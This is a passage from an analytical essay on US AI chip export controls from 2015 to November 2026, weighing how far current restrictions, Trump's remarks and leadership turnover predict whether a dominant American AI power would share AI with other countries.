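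That last case fits the United States badly, since its president shows no sign of hiding a wish to stay ahead. AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported him worrying aloud in Dublin on 13 September about giving up America's edge over China. The case in which neither type restricts is also ruled out, because Washington does restrict. So either officials in Washington worry little about looking hostile, and the restrictions reveal little, or they worry about it roughly as much as they value the security benefit, and the restrictions reveal a lot.

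Restricting a shipment to a university in Portugal has a much smaller security benefit than restricting one to a leading Chinese developer, so the rules for countries like Portugal can be better evidence of how a dominant AI power would behave than the rules for China.

### Details that could separate the types

American rules restrict chips according to the buyer's ownership and the amount of computing power, so a drug company with a Shanghai parent faces the same limits as an arms manufacturer. A purely military policy would restrict chips according to their use, but this difference reveals little because the same chip can be used to design a medicine or a weapon, and the seller can't see which. A sharer would probably draw the line broadly too. The rental threshold is more informative because it allows customers to rent roughly 760 H100s, which can run a great many diagnostic models. An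 excluder who objected to foreigners having AI at all would have little reason to allow that.

The treatment of friendly countries is a better test. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set no cap for 18 close allies and partners, but it would have limited most other countries, including Poland, Israel and Switzerland, to about 50,000 H100-class chips each through 2027. DeepSeek, a single Chinese company, reportedly had about that many. Few people in Washington saw Poland or Switzerland as a military threat, so military rivalry explains the caps less well than it explains the ban on selling the best chips to China.

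The caps still had a security rationale, because smugglers look for countries with the weakest border controls and a cap limits how much can leak through any one of them. The rule also exempted orders of up to about 1,700 chips, enough for most universities and hospitals, and a government could raise its cap by signing a technology-security agreement with Washington. A sharer might have designed these features, but a sharer worried only about leaks could have allowed sales to any buyer that passed an inspection, without limiting the national total. If 60 of 100 excluders and 30 of 100 sharers would have written such a rule, L is 2, well above the figure for the controls on China. This estimate applies to the officials who wrote the rule. The next administration declined to enforce the caps and then repealed them, so they are poor evidence about the present government.

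The November 2026 rule applies to friendly countries more selectively, requiring licences for Brazil and four countries in Southeast Asia. Some evidence supports the official worry about diversion, at least in Southeast Asia. Rhodium Group describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American AI compute to Chinese customers. On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to its trade blacklist.

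The exemption for qualifying companies with American parents is more suspicious than the licence requirement itself. A government thinking only of security might write the exemption this way, because an American parent is easier to punish if chips go missing. A government that wanted Americans to own the world's compute would also write it this way, but would be less likely to add an equivalent route for trustworthy local firms. An L of perhaps 1.5 seems fair. Other countries would still get AI services under such an arrangement, but from a provider that could cut them off.

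How the government relaxes a rule can also show what the rule was for. Fortune (2025) reported that in August 2025 the Trump administration announced plans to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers in exchange for 15% of the proceeds. Nvidia said that month that the government had not issued a regulation to implement the plan. The later H200 arrangement had security conditions, the 25% tariff and ten approved buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Several big Chinese internet companies got about 10,000 chips each.

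These sales fit a wish for money, a concession in trade talks, or the theory that China should stay dependent on American hardware, so they shouldn't be read as generosity. They are slight evidence against the idea that Washington wants exclusion for its own sake, because a government that wanted that would be unlikely to give it up for a quarter of the sale price. They also make the record harder to interpret. Rhodium Group expects American policy to keep wavering, because fears of Chinese retaliation and the shifting influence of White House advisers keep the government from committing to either course. Policy reveals less about any lasting disposition when it depends more on which advisers have influence with the president at the time.

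A stated condition for ending the controls would be better evidence than any of this. The H200 terms set out how a particular sale could go ahead, but not what China would have to do, or how large the American lead would have to become, before sales were unrestricted. A government that planned to share would find such a condition easy to accept, because it would expect to relax the controls anyway. A government that planned to exclude others would be giving up controls it wanted to keep, though it could still promise now and break its word later.

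### What a remark adds to a rule

On 26 September 2026, two days after hosting Xi Jinping at the White House, Trump told reporters that he did not want to "integrate" American and Chinese work on AI. Reuters' *Trump says he does not want to 'integrate' with China on AI* (2026) quoted his reason: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other".

On a narrow reading, "each other" means the United States and China, so the remark is about joint work with one rival. A president could refuse to pool research with Beijing and still send medicines to Kenya. Amodei has made a similar distinction.

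But the reason Trump gave matters more than the refusal. The plan to lead first and share afterwards assumes that a secure lead makes sharing safe, whereas Trump treated the lead as a reason not to share. If he meant that as a general principle, a dominant power would be the least willing to share, because it would have the largest lead. His reason is more direct evidence than any chip rule of how American policy would change as the lead grew. However, he was speaking about a race that he thought the United States could still lose, and a country with no rival left might not think of itself as "leading" in that sense.

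Three days later Trump gave a commercial reason. According to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*, he said that cooperating with Xi on governing AI would make it harder for American firms to build better products than their Chinese competitors. He also said the United States was ahead of "China and everyone else" and he wanted to keep it that way. This is somewhat worse for outsiders than a military reason, because a wish to keep American companies ahead of everyone else might be a reason to withhold AI from Brazil, while fear of the Chinese army would not.

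Statements like this are easy to make, but a leader who planned to shut foreigners out and wanted their trust would promise to share, so an unflattering statement deserves more belief than a flattering one. But voters were also listening. The midterm elections were less than six weeks away, and a president who privately intended to share might still tell voters that he was keeping the lead.

Trump's statements also tend to be stricter than his policies. The Washington Times (2025) reported that in November 2025 he said of the most advanced chips that he would not let "anybody have them other than the United States". Taken literally, that would have cut off Britain and Japan. A year later, his government's rules let a data centre in Norway buy them without a licence, provided it limits how many it rents to certain customers. In the same quarter that he said leaders don't open up, Nvidia sold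 China the $2.4 billion of chips under licences from his government. When his remarks and the rules conflict, the rules better predict what the government will do in the near term, because they are what customs officers enforce.

The remark can still add to the rule as evidence of disposition. How much it adds depends on how likely each type of president would be to say such a thing, given that he already restricts chips. Suppose 65% of excluders and 50% of sharers who restrict chips would. The remark then has an L of 1.3. Multiplying this by the 1.2 for the core controls gives about 1.5, and the probability of a disposition to share falls from 46% to 39%. On these guesses, the remark moves the estimate further than the controls on China did, because nearly every president would impose the controls but a sharer has some reason to avoid the remark.

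Counting the three September remarks as separate evidence would overstate their weight, because a president with one fixed idea about China will repeat it whenever reporters ask. If each remark multiplied the odds by 1.3, the probability would drop to 28%, but the second and third add very little to the first.

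## Changes of leader and changes of mind

The likelihood ratios so far concern the officials who make chip policy in 2026. The US Constitution doesn't let anyone win the presidency more than twice, so Trump should leave office by January 2029, and many of his officials will go with him. Those who stay may change their minds. In the earlier formula, k is the chance that today's disposition lasts until the actor becomes dominant. The example used 0.7 for k, with no explanation of where such a number might come from.

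### The realist case against projecting intentions

Many realists, scholars of international relations who explain what states do mainly by their power and need for security, think that governments can't safely infer one another's future intentions from their present ones. John Mearsheimer argued in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that states can never be certain what others intend, and that benign intentions can quickly turn hostile. Dale Copeland argued in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that a declining power may consider war even if it believes its rising rival is peaceful today, because it can't know what the rival will want once it is stronger.

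Sebastian Rosato made the fullest case that states can't reliably judge each other's intentions in "The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers", which he summarised in a policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015). He rejects each clue a government might use. Historians with access to the archives still disagree about whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union wanted security or domination. Even a state that only wants security may seek it by eliminating its rivals. Shared ideology didn't keep Germany from fighting four other liberal great powers in the First World War. Rosato also doubts that voters restrain democratic leaders much, since leaders have better information and more authority on security matters. This counts against Amodei's plan, which relies on a coalition of democracies.

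Rosato allows that a state's past actions can be informative, but only if it still has the same leader with the same goals, in the same domestic and international circumstances. A dominant AI power would not meet these conditions even under the same leader, because becoming dominant would transform its international circumstances. Rosato considers future intentions even harder to know than present ones, since new people may take over or the same people may rethink their plans. He lists new technology among the things that might make them reconsider.

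In *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015), Charles Glaser, Andrew Kydd, Mark Haas and John Owen replied to Rosato's article. All four had previously defended ways of judging intentions. Glaser and Kydd had argued that a state that only wants security can show it through restraint that a more aggressive state would be unwilling to exercise. Haas had emphasised ideological similarity, and Owen the trust between liberal democracies.

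Rosato defended his position against the optimists in a later book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics*. One chapter, *Against Optimism*, addresses the argument that several weak clues can together make a reliable guide. He generally objects to indirect evidence because it fits both benign and malign intentions. He applies this even to supposed cases of mutual trust, such as Britain and the United States between 1895 and 1906, when he thinks each remained acutely uncertain about the other. Yoder's view that the two countries' goals were largely compatible by then doesn't contradict this, since two governments can have compatible goals without knowing it.

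Rosato's objection is weaker against small changes of belief about a government's type than against confidence about it. Evidence can fit both types of government and still fit one better. Suppose an observer who thinks there is a 50% chance that a government is a sharer sees five independent clues, each 1.5 times as likely from an excluder as from a sharer. Their combined likelihood ratio is about 7.6, which would lower that chance to about 12%. Real clues, such as Trump's three remarks about China, are rarely independent, so the chance would fall less.

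His point about the future is harder to answer. An observer can learn more about today's officials from more clues, but the clues don't make those officials stay in office or keep their views any longer. In the formula, more clues can raise L but not k.

### Current interests or past conduct

Daryl Press argued in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that leaders in a crisis judge an opponent by its current power and interests. He looked at the 1930s and the Cold War and found no evidence that Nazi leaders or American policymakers predicted their opponents' behavior from whether those opponents had backed down before. By analogy, foreign governments facing a dominant United States would pay little attention to its old chip rules and would instead consider what it could do to them and what it would gain.

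Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), argue that Press looked for the effect at the wrong time. Leaders may have used an opponent's record to work out its interests before the crisis began, and then talked only about those interests. For example, Argentina's military government expected Britain not to fight for the Falkland Islands in 1982, partly because Britain had given way over Suez and Rhodesia. Argentine officials discussed that record before they invaded, so a historian who read only what they said during the crisis would miss its influence.

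Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo therefore studied which countries get challenged in the first place, using a dataset of 2,332 threats, shows of force and clashes between countries from 1816 to 2001. A country that had backed down without fighting in the previous year was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that hadn't backed down in ten years. The comparison adjusts for how many disputes each country had recently been in. Countries with no part in the original dispute also became more likely to challenge the country that backed down, but only by about 60%.

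The subject of the dispute mattered too. Backing down over territory made a new territorial challenge more than 15 times as likely, while backing down over something else had a much smaller effect that could have been due to chance. If reputations for sharing work similarly, years of withholding chips should affect expectations about chips more than expectations about medicines.

These results concern a reputation for standing firm, not for generosity. They also show how challengers behaved, and challengers can be wrong, as Argentina was. *What American Credibility Myth?*, a shorter version of Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's argument published in War on the Rocks, cites evidence of reputations in other areas, including honesty and government debt. A critic who replied there agreed that a country's record probably influences its adversaries, but denied that the United States must intervene in one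 country to be able to coerce another.

The study also had to assume how quickly a reputation fades. In its main measure, an episode of backing down counts fully the next year, loses a tenth of its weight each year after that, and has no weight after a decade. On that scale, the chip controls of October 2022 would have no weight by 2033. But the government has kept renewing and extending them, and each new rule would start the ten-year decline again.

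### How much drift a rival can tolerate

Patell and Guest show that the possibility of a later change can undo reassurance that works today. Suppose that in their model of preventive war the United States has convinced its rival that present US leaders are restrained. Let p be the chance that the United States turns aggressive before it gains overwhelming power, V the rival's loss if the United States then dominates it, and c the rival's loss from a war now.

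If the rival waits, it loses V with probability p, so its expected loss is pV. If it fights, it loses c. It therefore holds back only if pV ≤ c, which means

p ≤ c / V

With c = 10 and V = 100, the rival tolerates a chance of up to 10%. At 8%, waiting has an expected loss of 8, so the rival waits. At 20%, the expected loss is 20, so it fights, even though it trusts the current leaders.

A 10% limit on the total chance of turning aggressive becomes strict if the rival has to wait a long time. If the chance is the same at each of five elections, it can't be more than about 2.1% per election, because a 97.9% chance of avoiding aggression at each one gives about a 90% chance of avoiding it at all five.

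Patell and Guest apply the threshold to a case in which the United States has accepted a penalty for exploiting its power. A penalty large enough to deter an aggressive government would also deter a restrained government that later became aggressive. Drift therefore causes trouble only under an extra assumption, either that the new leaders want domination more than the government the penalty was designed to deter, or that the reassurance depended on the old leaders' character. Patell and Guest also suggest that continuing diplomacy can help, because repeated contact gives the rival fresh evidence about whether American aims have changed.

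The same arithmetic applies to choices much milder than war. Suppose Brazil can rely on American AI services, or pay 10 to build a weaker system of its own. If it relies on the Americans and they later cut it off, it loses 100. Brazil should pay for its own system if it thinks the chance of being cut off is above 10%. An American president's sincere promise of access might not change Brazil's decision, because its doubts would be about later presidents.

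### Drift also weakens bad news

Patell and Guest's calculation allows for a restrained state becoming aggressive but not for the reverse. If leaders and opinions can change, a government that excludes others today may also be followed by a more generous one. Realists usually stress the danger that a friendly rival will turn unfriendly, but their argument also implies that an unfriendly rival may become friendly.

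Some evidence suggests that governments take this into account. PRI's *Leftovers* (2021), a newsletter article, describes a study by Schub of military spending, changes of leader and the outbreak of war. Rivals of a state with high military spending were less likely to go to war with it if that state had changed leaders often. They could reasonably hope that a leader who was easier to live with would soon take over.

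An expected change of government can also lead a rival to act sooner. The Monkey Cage's *Big elections are coming in 2019* (2019) gives the example of the Balkan League, which attacked the Ottoman Empire in 1912 partly because it feared that a nationalist revolution would bring in a government that would fight harder. So whether expected turnover leads a rival to wait depends on who it thinks will take power next.

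The effect on an observer's beliefs is easier to calculate. In the earlier example, seeing restrictions lowered the observer's estimate of the chance that a government was disposed to share from 50% to 25%. Suppose the disposition has an 80% chance of surviving each election. If it doesn't survive, the observer knows nothing about its replacement and goes back to 50%. After one election, the estimate is 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 50% = 30%. After five, it is about 42%.

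Evidence from a generous policy also weakens with each election. If such a policy had raised the estimate to 75%, the observer should lower it to 70% when predicting behaviour after one election, and to 58% after five. Someone who dismisses American promises because a later president could break them should also give less weight to American restrictions, because a later president could lift them. The two cases would differ if change were more likely in one direction, for example because leaders became more aggressive as their country approached dominance.

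### Whether dispositions belong to leaders or countries

A change of president matters less if the disposition belongs to the country, meaning its voters, parties and institutions, than if it belongs to the president. Researchers have mostly studied this through reputations. *Leaders, States, and Reputations* (Wu and Wolford, 2018) points out that the historical record is hard to use because leaders avoid actions that would badly damage their reputations, so the worst damage rarely appears in the data.

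Renshon, Dafoe and Huth ran experiments in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* (2018). They gave 1,804 people in the United States a story about a dispute between two imaginary countries. They varied whether Country A had stood firm or backed down in earlier disputes, whether it had done so under its current leader or a previous one, and whether its leader had complete control over foreign policy or very little.

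Overall, people put the chance that Country A would stand firm at 80% if it had stood firm before and 35% if it hadn't. When the leader had complete control, a record of standing firm raised the estimate by 51 percentage points if the same leader was still in office and by 28 points if someone else had taken over. The gap was smaller when leaders had little control. A second experiment, about a realistic crisis between the United States and Iran, found the same pattern with smaller gaps of 11 and 5 points.

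So respondents treated just over half of what they had learned about a country with a powerful leader as still true after that leader left. They were members of the public, and the experiment didn't test whether their judgment was correct. Their judgment also suggests a different model of change from the repeated 0.8. The first change of leader may remove the leader's part of a disposition, and the country's part may then last through many more changes.

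Chip policy currently seems to depend heavily on the president. Washington relaxed the H200 rules after Nvidia's chief executive spent months lobbying, which suggests that the White House can change course without much agreement from others. If Renshon and colleagues are right that reputations attach to whoever has influence, the present rules are better evidence about Trump than about the country. Observers should revise that judgment if Congress writes the controls into law.

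In contrast, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found no sign in their historical data that a change of leader wiped out a reputation for backing down. A country was about as likely to face a challenge whether or not the leader who had backed down was still in office. This finding is also about how other countries reacted, and they may react to an old record even when the new leader behaves differently.

In *Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change* (2015), Michaela Mattes, Brett Ashley Leeds and Royce Carroll compared countries' votes in the United Nations General Assembly before and after changes of leader. Votes shifted more when the new leader relied on different groups in society for support than the old one had, though this effect was weaker in democracies. This is the most useful of these studies for predicting conduct, but a UN vote commits a government to much less than an export rule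 does. It suggests that a president of the same party would probably preserve more of today's disposition than one from the other party.

We can roughly check the 0.8 against how often the White House changes parties, which it did after six of the nine presidential elections from 1992 to 2024. If we guess that each change of party has a 30% chance of replacing the disposition, and assume that other elections have no effect, the chance of surviving an average election is 1 − (6/9 × 0.3) = 0.8.

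The presidency has changed parties once since AI chip controls began, when Trump succeeded Joe Biden in January 2025. His administration kept the core restrictions on China but dropped the caps on countries such as Poland and Switzerland. The caps were the better evidence of a disposition to exclude, so their removal weakens the case for predicting later behavior from present policy. Almost any president would have kept the China restrictions, so their survival doesn't show that Biden's and Trump's officials shared a disposition.

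A new president's first decisions may also be misleading. *The Turnover Trap* (Wolford 2007) models a country whose successive leaders can differ in their resolve, which rivals can't observe. The political scientist Amanda Licht explains the trap in a Binghamton University account of later research. A rival is tempted to test a new leader in the hope of winning concessions, while the leader, afraid of looking weak, acts tougher than a more experienced leader with the same resolve would.

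That research is Wu, Licht and Wolford's *Same as the Old Boss*, which covers rival countries from 1918 to 2007 and finds that disputes become less likely to escalate as leaders spend longer in office. Wu, Licht and Wolford expected the trap to be most likely in democracies when the new leader had no connection to the predecessor's supporters. According to Inkstick's *The Leftovers*, this is because when the governing party wins again with a new leader, foreign governments can assume that the leader's preferences are much like the old one's, so a show of aggression is unlikely to change many minds.

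A president from the opposition party in 2029 would therefore have a reason to be strict with China at first, whether or not they meant to share AI later. Strict rules in that president's first year would be weaker evidence than the same rules in the third year that the president was inclined to exclude others.

Policies also change under the same leader. In January 2026 Trump's government made it easier to sell H200s to China, and in November it made it harder to rent chips to Chinese companies. Amodei has changed his position too. In 2025 his company supported laws that required AI developers to disclose their safety practices. By June 2026 he wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models, as he explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He attributed the change to stronger evidence of risk, so his values may not have changed. Officials might likewise loosen or tighten chip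 rules because they learn something new, so it is hard to tell from policy alone whether their disposition has stayed the same.

### How many elections away

How much these changes matter depends on how soon an actor could become dominant. In the same essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws, which relate computing power to capability, hold for "only a year or two longer". Powerful AI would then arrive between mid-2027 and mid-2028, before the next presidential election.

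The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, also from June 2026, gives much later dates. The institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records, when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median superforecaster said 2047 and the median expert said 2050.

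Amodei's powerful AI, which he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", could arrive before AI can beat strong professionals in every occupation, which is the institute's milestone. The forecasts are therefore closer than their dates suggest, though the difference in milestones probably doesn't explain all of the gap of about 20 years. Reaching either milestone also wouldn't necessarily make a country dominant. Amodei suggests that an army could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines if its opponent's country were three years ahead in AI, but a country might reach powerful AI first with a smaller lead.

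The table sets k to 0.8, the chance of survival per election. The other values, including the likelihood ratio of 3, come from the earlier example. That ratio is well above the 1.2 suggested for the core controls on China.

| When the dominant power emerges | Presidential elections first | Chance the disposition survives | Fall in the probability of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before November 2028 | 0 | 1 | 12 points |
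| 2030 | 1 | 0.8 | 10 points |
| 2047 | 5 | 0.33 | 4 points |
| 2050 | 6 | 0.26 | 3 points |

Today's restrictions are therefore about three times as informative if dominance arrives before the next election as if it arrives in 2047. For an observer who thinks 2030 and 2047 are equally likely, the average survival chance is about 0.56. If the experiments on reputation are a better model and about 55% of a disposition belongs to the country, the survival chance is about 0.55 after one change of president and stays there. The fall is then about 7 points in both 2030 and 2047.

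People who expect powerful AI soon should give present policy more weight as evidence, including when it points to an outcome they don't want. Amodei expects powerful AI very soon and also promises that the benefits will spread. His June essay keeps the plan for a coalition that gradually admits other countries that meet its standards. Even if the coalition became dominant by 2028, later governments would have to admit most of those countries, so the promise to share would have to last through more elections than the policy of exclusion.

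If dominance is 20 years away, observers will also see much more evidence before it arrives. By 2047, several more presidents will have decided who gets advanced AI. Fewer elections will fall between the latest of those decisions and dominance, so they should usually be a better guide than anything the US government did in 2026.

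## Laws, agencies and habits as reasons for continuity

People who expect exclusion to last can accept that a different president will be in charge if dominance comes in 2047, because they think that president will inherit the existing export controls.

Scholars have proposed several reasons why policies outlast the people who made them. These reasons lead to different predictions about AI, and some apply as much to policies of sharing AI as to policies of excluding others from it.

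### Why a policy might outlast its makers

Paul Pierson's *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) is a standard account of path dependence in government. Under increasing returns, each step along a path makes another step in the same direction more attractive, because people have already paid the set-up costs, get better at what they are doing, and plan around the outcome they expect.

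Pierson illustrates the idea with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. In this case, red stands for a decision to restrict chips. If the first draw is red, the share of red balls rises from 50% to 67%, but the hundredth draw moves it by less than one percentage point. Early accidents therefore matter much more than later ones. The current share of red balls is also the best estimate of the long-run share, so if chip policy worked like the urn, today's policy would be a good guide to 2047.

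Chip controls have some of these features. BIS has trained officers to assess licences, exporters have bought software to screen customers, and Nvidia has stopped counting on Chinese revenue in its forecasts. But a president can withdraw a regulation, and Pierson's urn has no equivalent of that. The controls also hurt Nvidia, a very rich company that therefore has a reason to fight each new restriction. At a hearing in December 2026, Senator Jim Banks told Jensen Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against an earlier Banks bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

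Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, argues that large organisations act through rehearsed routines, so the best prediction of what they will do tomorrow is what they do today. For example, the Soviet Union wanted to keep its missiles in Cuba secret, but its crews laid out the air-defence sites in the same pattern they used at home, which American analysts recognised in aerial photographs.

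BIS similarly reused an existing list of countries for its AI rules. Other officials had compiled the list, which covers countries under a US arms embargo, for other reasons. It includes Haiti and Somalia, so a Somali hospital needs a licence to import a single H100, even though US officials are unlikely to be worried about Somalia training a frontier model. If a dominant United States kept using such lists, it could exclude poor countries without anyone deciding to.

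Allison also wrote that routines typically break down after a large change in budget or a dramatic failure. Routines can be lenient, and an agency that is used to approving licences or not pursuing smuggling cases will tend to continue.

Habits can preserve a policy through individual officials. In *The Logic of Habit in International Relations* (2010), Ted Hopf argued that officials often treat another country as a friend or an enemy without considering the alternatives, which helps both alliances and rivalries last. A generation of officials who had only ever refused China chips might never ask whether the original danger had passed. But habits weaken when people face something unfamiliar and have to think, and becoming dominant would be very unfamiliar. American chip policy also doesn't look very habitual at present, since officials constantly argue about it in public.

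Patrick Porter's *Why America's Grand Strategy Has Not Changed* (2018) attributes continuity to both power and habit. Porter asked why the United States kept pursuing military primacy after the Soviet Union collapsed, and again after Donald Trump, who had attacked much of the existing strategy, won the 2016 election. He argued that American power made primacy possible, while a foreign-policy establishment of officials, think tanks and former officials kept alternatives from being seriously considered. He thought change would require both a severe shock and a president willing to accept the political damage.

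Porter's argument only partly supports a forecast of general exclusion. The strategy he describes includes staying ahead of rivals but also bringing other countries into American-designed markets and institutions. If it continues, allies will probably get good access to AI on American terms, and China won't.

The establishment also loses sometimes. When the Trump administration reversed itself in mid-2025 and agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China, security experts and officials from Trump's first term wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, calling the decision a "strategic misstep". Phenomenal World (2025), which reported the letter, noted that as late as March of that year no major technology company had dared to suggest giving China leading AI hardware. The seemingly solid political consensus against doing so lasted only a few more months.

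John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) is the most hopeful of these works for anyone counting on a promise to share. He studied what the winners did after the major wars that ended in 1815, 1919 and 1945. A winner can dominate the losers and its weaker allies, leave them to themselves, or bind itself through institutions that limit how it uses its power. If it binds itself, others accept its leadership more willingly, which makes the arrangement easier to maintain and more likely to survive the winner's decline. Ikenberry thought democracies were better at binding themselves because outsiders can observe and influence their decisions.

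Institutions of this kind would sustain sharing as a control statute sustains exclusion, but someone has to build them first. So far, Washington's main international arrangements on chips coordinate refusals to supply them. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), an article comparing current policy with Cold War controls, describes how the Biden administration negotiated restrictions with close allies that are important to the semiconductor industry. No comparable agreement obliges the United States to supply anyone.

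### Restrictions that lasted

The Jackson-Vanik amendment, part of the Trade Act of 1974, denied normal tariffs to communist countries that restricted emigration. Congress was mainly concerned about Soviet Jews. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and in 1994 President Clinton found that Russia fully complied with the emigration test. Congress did not repeal the amendment for Russia until December 2012, 18 years after that finding.

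The amendment lasted partly through inertia and partly because members of Congress found it useful in unrelated disputes, including one over American poultry exports. They gave it up only after Russia joined the World Trade Organization in 2012, when keeping it would have put American exporters at a disadvantage. The repeal bill also imposed new sanctions on Russian officials.

The amendment had much less practical effect than its long life suggests. It allowed waivers, and Russia received normal tariffs year by year from 1992. China also had annual waivers for about two decades before Congress made its normal tariff status permanent. Someone could have correctly predicted in 1992 that the law would survive for 20 years and still have been wrong to expect punitive tariffs on Russian goods throughout that time.

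The Wolf Amendment has been more restrictive in practice. Since 2011 it has barred NASA from using its funds to cooperate bilaterally with China without special permission. Its author, Representative Frank Wolf, left Congress in January 2015, but Congress has kept renewing the provision in annual spending bills. The amendment allows exceptions, and in 2023 NASA used one to let researchers it funds apply to study moon rocks that a Chinese mission had brought back.

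These cases show that restrictions can last, but they are poor evidence of how often they do, because people remember them for their longevity. If Congress passed ten restrictions a year, nine lasting two years and one lasting 36, there would eventually be 18 short-lived and 36 long-lived restrictions in force at any time. Two-thirds of the restrictions in force would then be long-lived, even though 90% of those Congress passed lasted only two years.

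Several recent chip restrictions disappeared quickly. The government stopped supporting the AI Diffusion Rule after four months, and a licence requirement kept H20 chips out of China for about three. In September 2025, BIS extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed firms, then suspended the change within six weeks as part of a truce with Beijing.

An observer can correct for this bias by looking at a restriction's age. In the example, anything more than two years old must be one of the long-lived restrictions. By the same reasoning, the core controls on China, which date from 2022, are much more likely to last than the November 2026 rule, which is less than three weeks old.

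### Chip controls since 2015

The record begins before 2022 if we count supercomputer chips. In February 2015 the Obama administration put four Chinese supercomputing institutions on the Entity List, the trade blacklist of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods. The administration had concluded that their machines were contributing to nuclear-weapons work. The listing stopped Intel from supplying processors to upgrade Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer. Trump blacklisted five more Chinese supercomputing organisations in 2019, and Joe Biden another seven in 2021.

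Trump's first administration also gave the system a firmer legal basis. The previous export-control statute had lapsed in 2001, and for 17 years presidents kept the controls in force by declaring a national emergency and renewing it annually. Congress ended this by passing the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which has no expiry date, as part of that year's defence bill.

In May 2019 the Trump administration blacklisted Huawei. A year later it extended the restrictions to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology. The press called the result a "lethal blow", and *Hard Then, Harder Now* collects several similar verdicts. Biden kept the restrictions, and in October 2022 his administration used the same technique to restrict advanced chips for all of China. This is the best example of Pierson's learning effect in the record, because officials who had worked out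 how to control foreign-made chips for one company could then do so for a country.

The October 2022 rules covered chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia designed versions with slower connections for China, so in October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and set a limit of 4,800 units of total processing performance, with a lower limit for some smaller chips. It also required licences for more than 40 additional countries, to make smuggling harder. Nvidia responded with the H20, a chip weak enough to stay below the limits. In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Diffusion Rule extended licensing to nearly the whole world.

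The second Trump administration abandoned that rule in May 2025. It had blocked sales of the H20 in April, and it reversed that decision in July. In December it approved sales of the H200, which has more than three times the processing performance that the 2023 limit allowed, in return for 25% of the proceeds. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* contrasts this with the same administration's AI Action Plan, whose stated priority is technological leadership. The rule on renting came eleven months later.

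The table shows what happened to six parts of the policy under each new president.

| Part of the policy | Obama to Trump, 2017 | Trump to Biden, 2021 | Biden to Trump, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Survived, and became permanent | Survived | Survived |
| Agency in charge | Survived | Survived | Survived, with weak enforcement until November 2026 |
| Principle of restricting China | Survived | Survived | Survived, with exceptions for sale |
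| Performance threshold | None specific to AI chips | Introduced in 2022, redrawn in 2023 | Case-by-case sales above the 2023 limit |
| Countries | Mainly China | More than 40 added, then nearly all | Worldwide system dropped, five countries added |
| Price of permission | None | None | 15% proposed, then 25% |

The authority, the agency and the principle survived all three changes of president. The threshold and the countries covered changed substantially under Biden and again under Trump, and the price appeared only in Trump's second term.

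Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough forecast from so short a record. Suppose an observer starts with no idea how durable something is, then sees it survive n changes of president without a failure. The chance that it survives the next m changes is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

With n = 3, the chance of surviving the next change is 4/5, or 80%. The chance of surviving the next five is 4/9, or about 44%. This is higher than the 33% that five independent 80% chances would give, because each further survival would be new evidence of durability.

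These figures probably make the controls look slightly more durable than they are, because "restricting China" is a very broad principle. This government sold China hundreds of thousands of powerful chips and still counted as upholding it.

A more serious difficulty is that the reason for the controls has survived too. China was a military rival in 2015, and it was a stronger one in 2022 and 2026. Three presidents might well have restricted chips each time even without laws or habits to influence them. Path dependence can be tested by seeing whether a policy lasts after the reasons for it go away. The reasons for Jackson-Vanik went away in 1994, and it remained law for another 18 years. The reasons for chip controls haven't gone away yet, and a secure American lead could be the first time they do.

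The history of controls on AI models offers a small clue. The Trump administration declined to enforce the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, but in 2026 it restricted Anthropic's Fable and Mythos. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology controls under Biden, told ChinaTalk that Commerce did this through a private letter to the company. The letter apparently limited access by foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad. Biden's officials had generally avoided such domestic limits for emerging technologies. Although it disliked Biden's policy, the Trump administration used the same legal authority and in one respect went further. Permanent powers make it easy for later officials to exclude others, whatever their aims.

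### How the November 2026 rule came about

In the year before the rule, Commerce was the department holding restrictions back. Curi and Caputo reported in *Scoop* (Axios, 11 November 2026) that it had not added any companies to the Entity List in more than a year. Their sources said officials from the White House and the intelligence agencies had been pressing Lutnick since autumn 2025 to act against Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation. Lutnick reportedly feared that doing so would escalate the trade war. When the subject came up at meetings of deputies, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary, said the decision was the secretary's.

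Two days after the 3 November midterm elections, according to the same sources, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked Lutnick in the White House Situation Room why Megaspeed wasn't on the list. Lutnick said he would look into it. A Commerce spokesperson denied that the conversation took place. The two men are old rivals who both wanted the Treasury job, so anonymous accounts that favour one of them deserve some suspicion.

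Bessent made the disagreement public on 13 November, when he said on television that Treasury, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed listed for months, but that Commerce "has the pen". *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026) called this an unusually public rebuke. Bessent also said Trump had made it very clear that China should receive no Nvidia chips above the H100. But Trump's government had been licensing sales of the H200, which is above the H100, to China since January.

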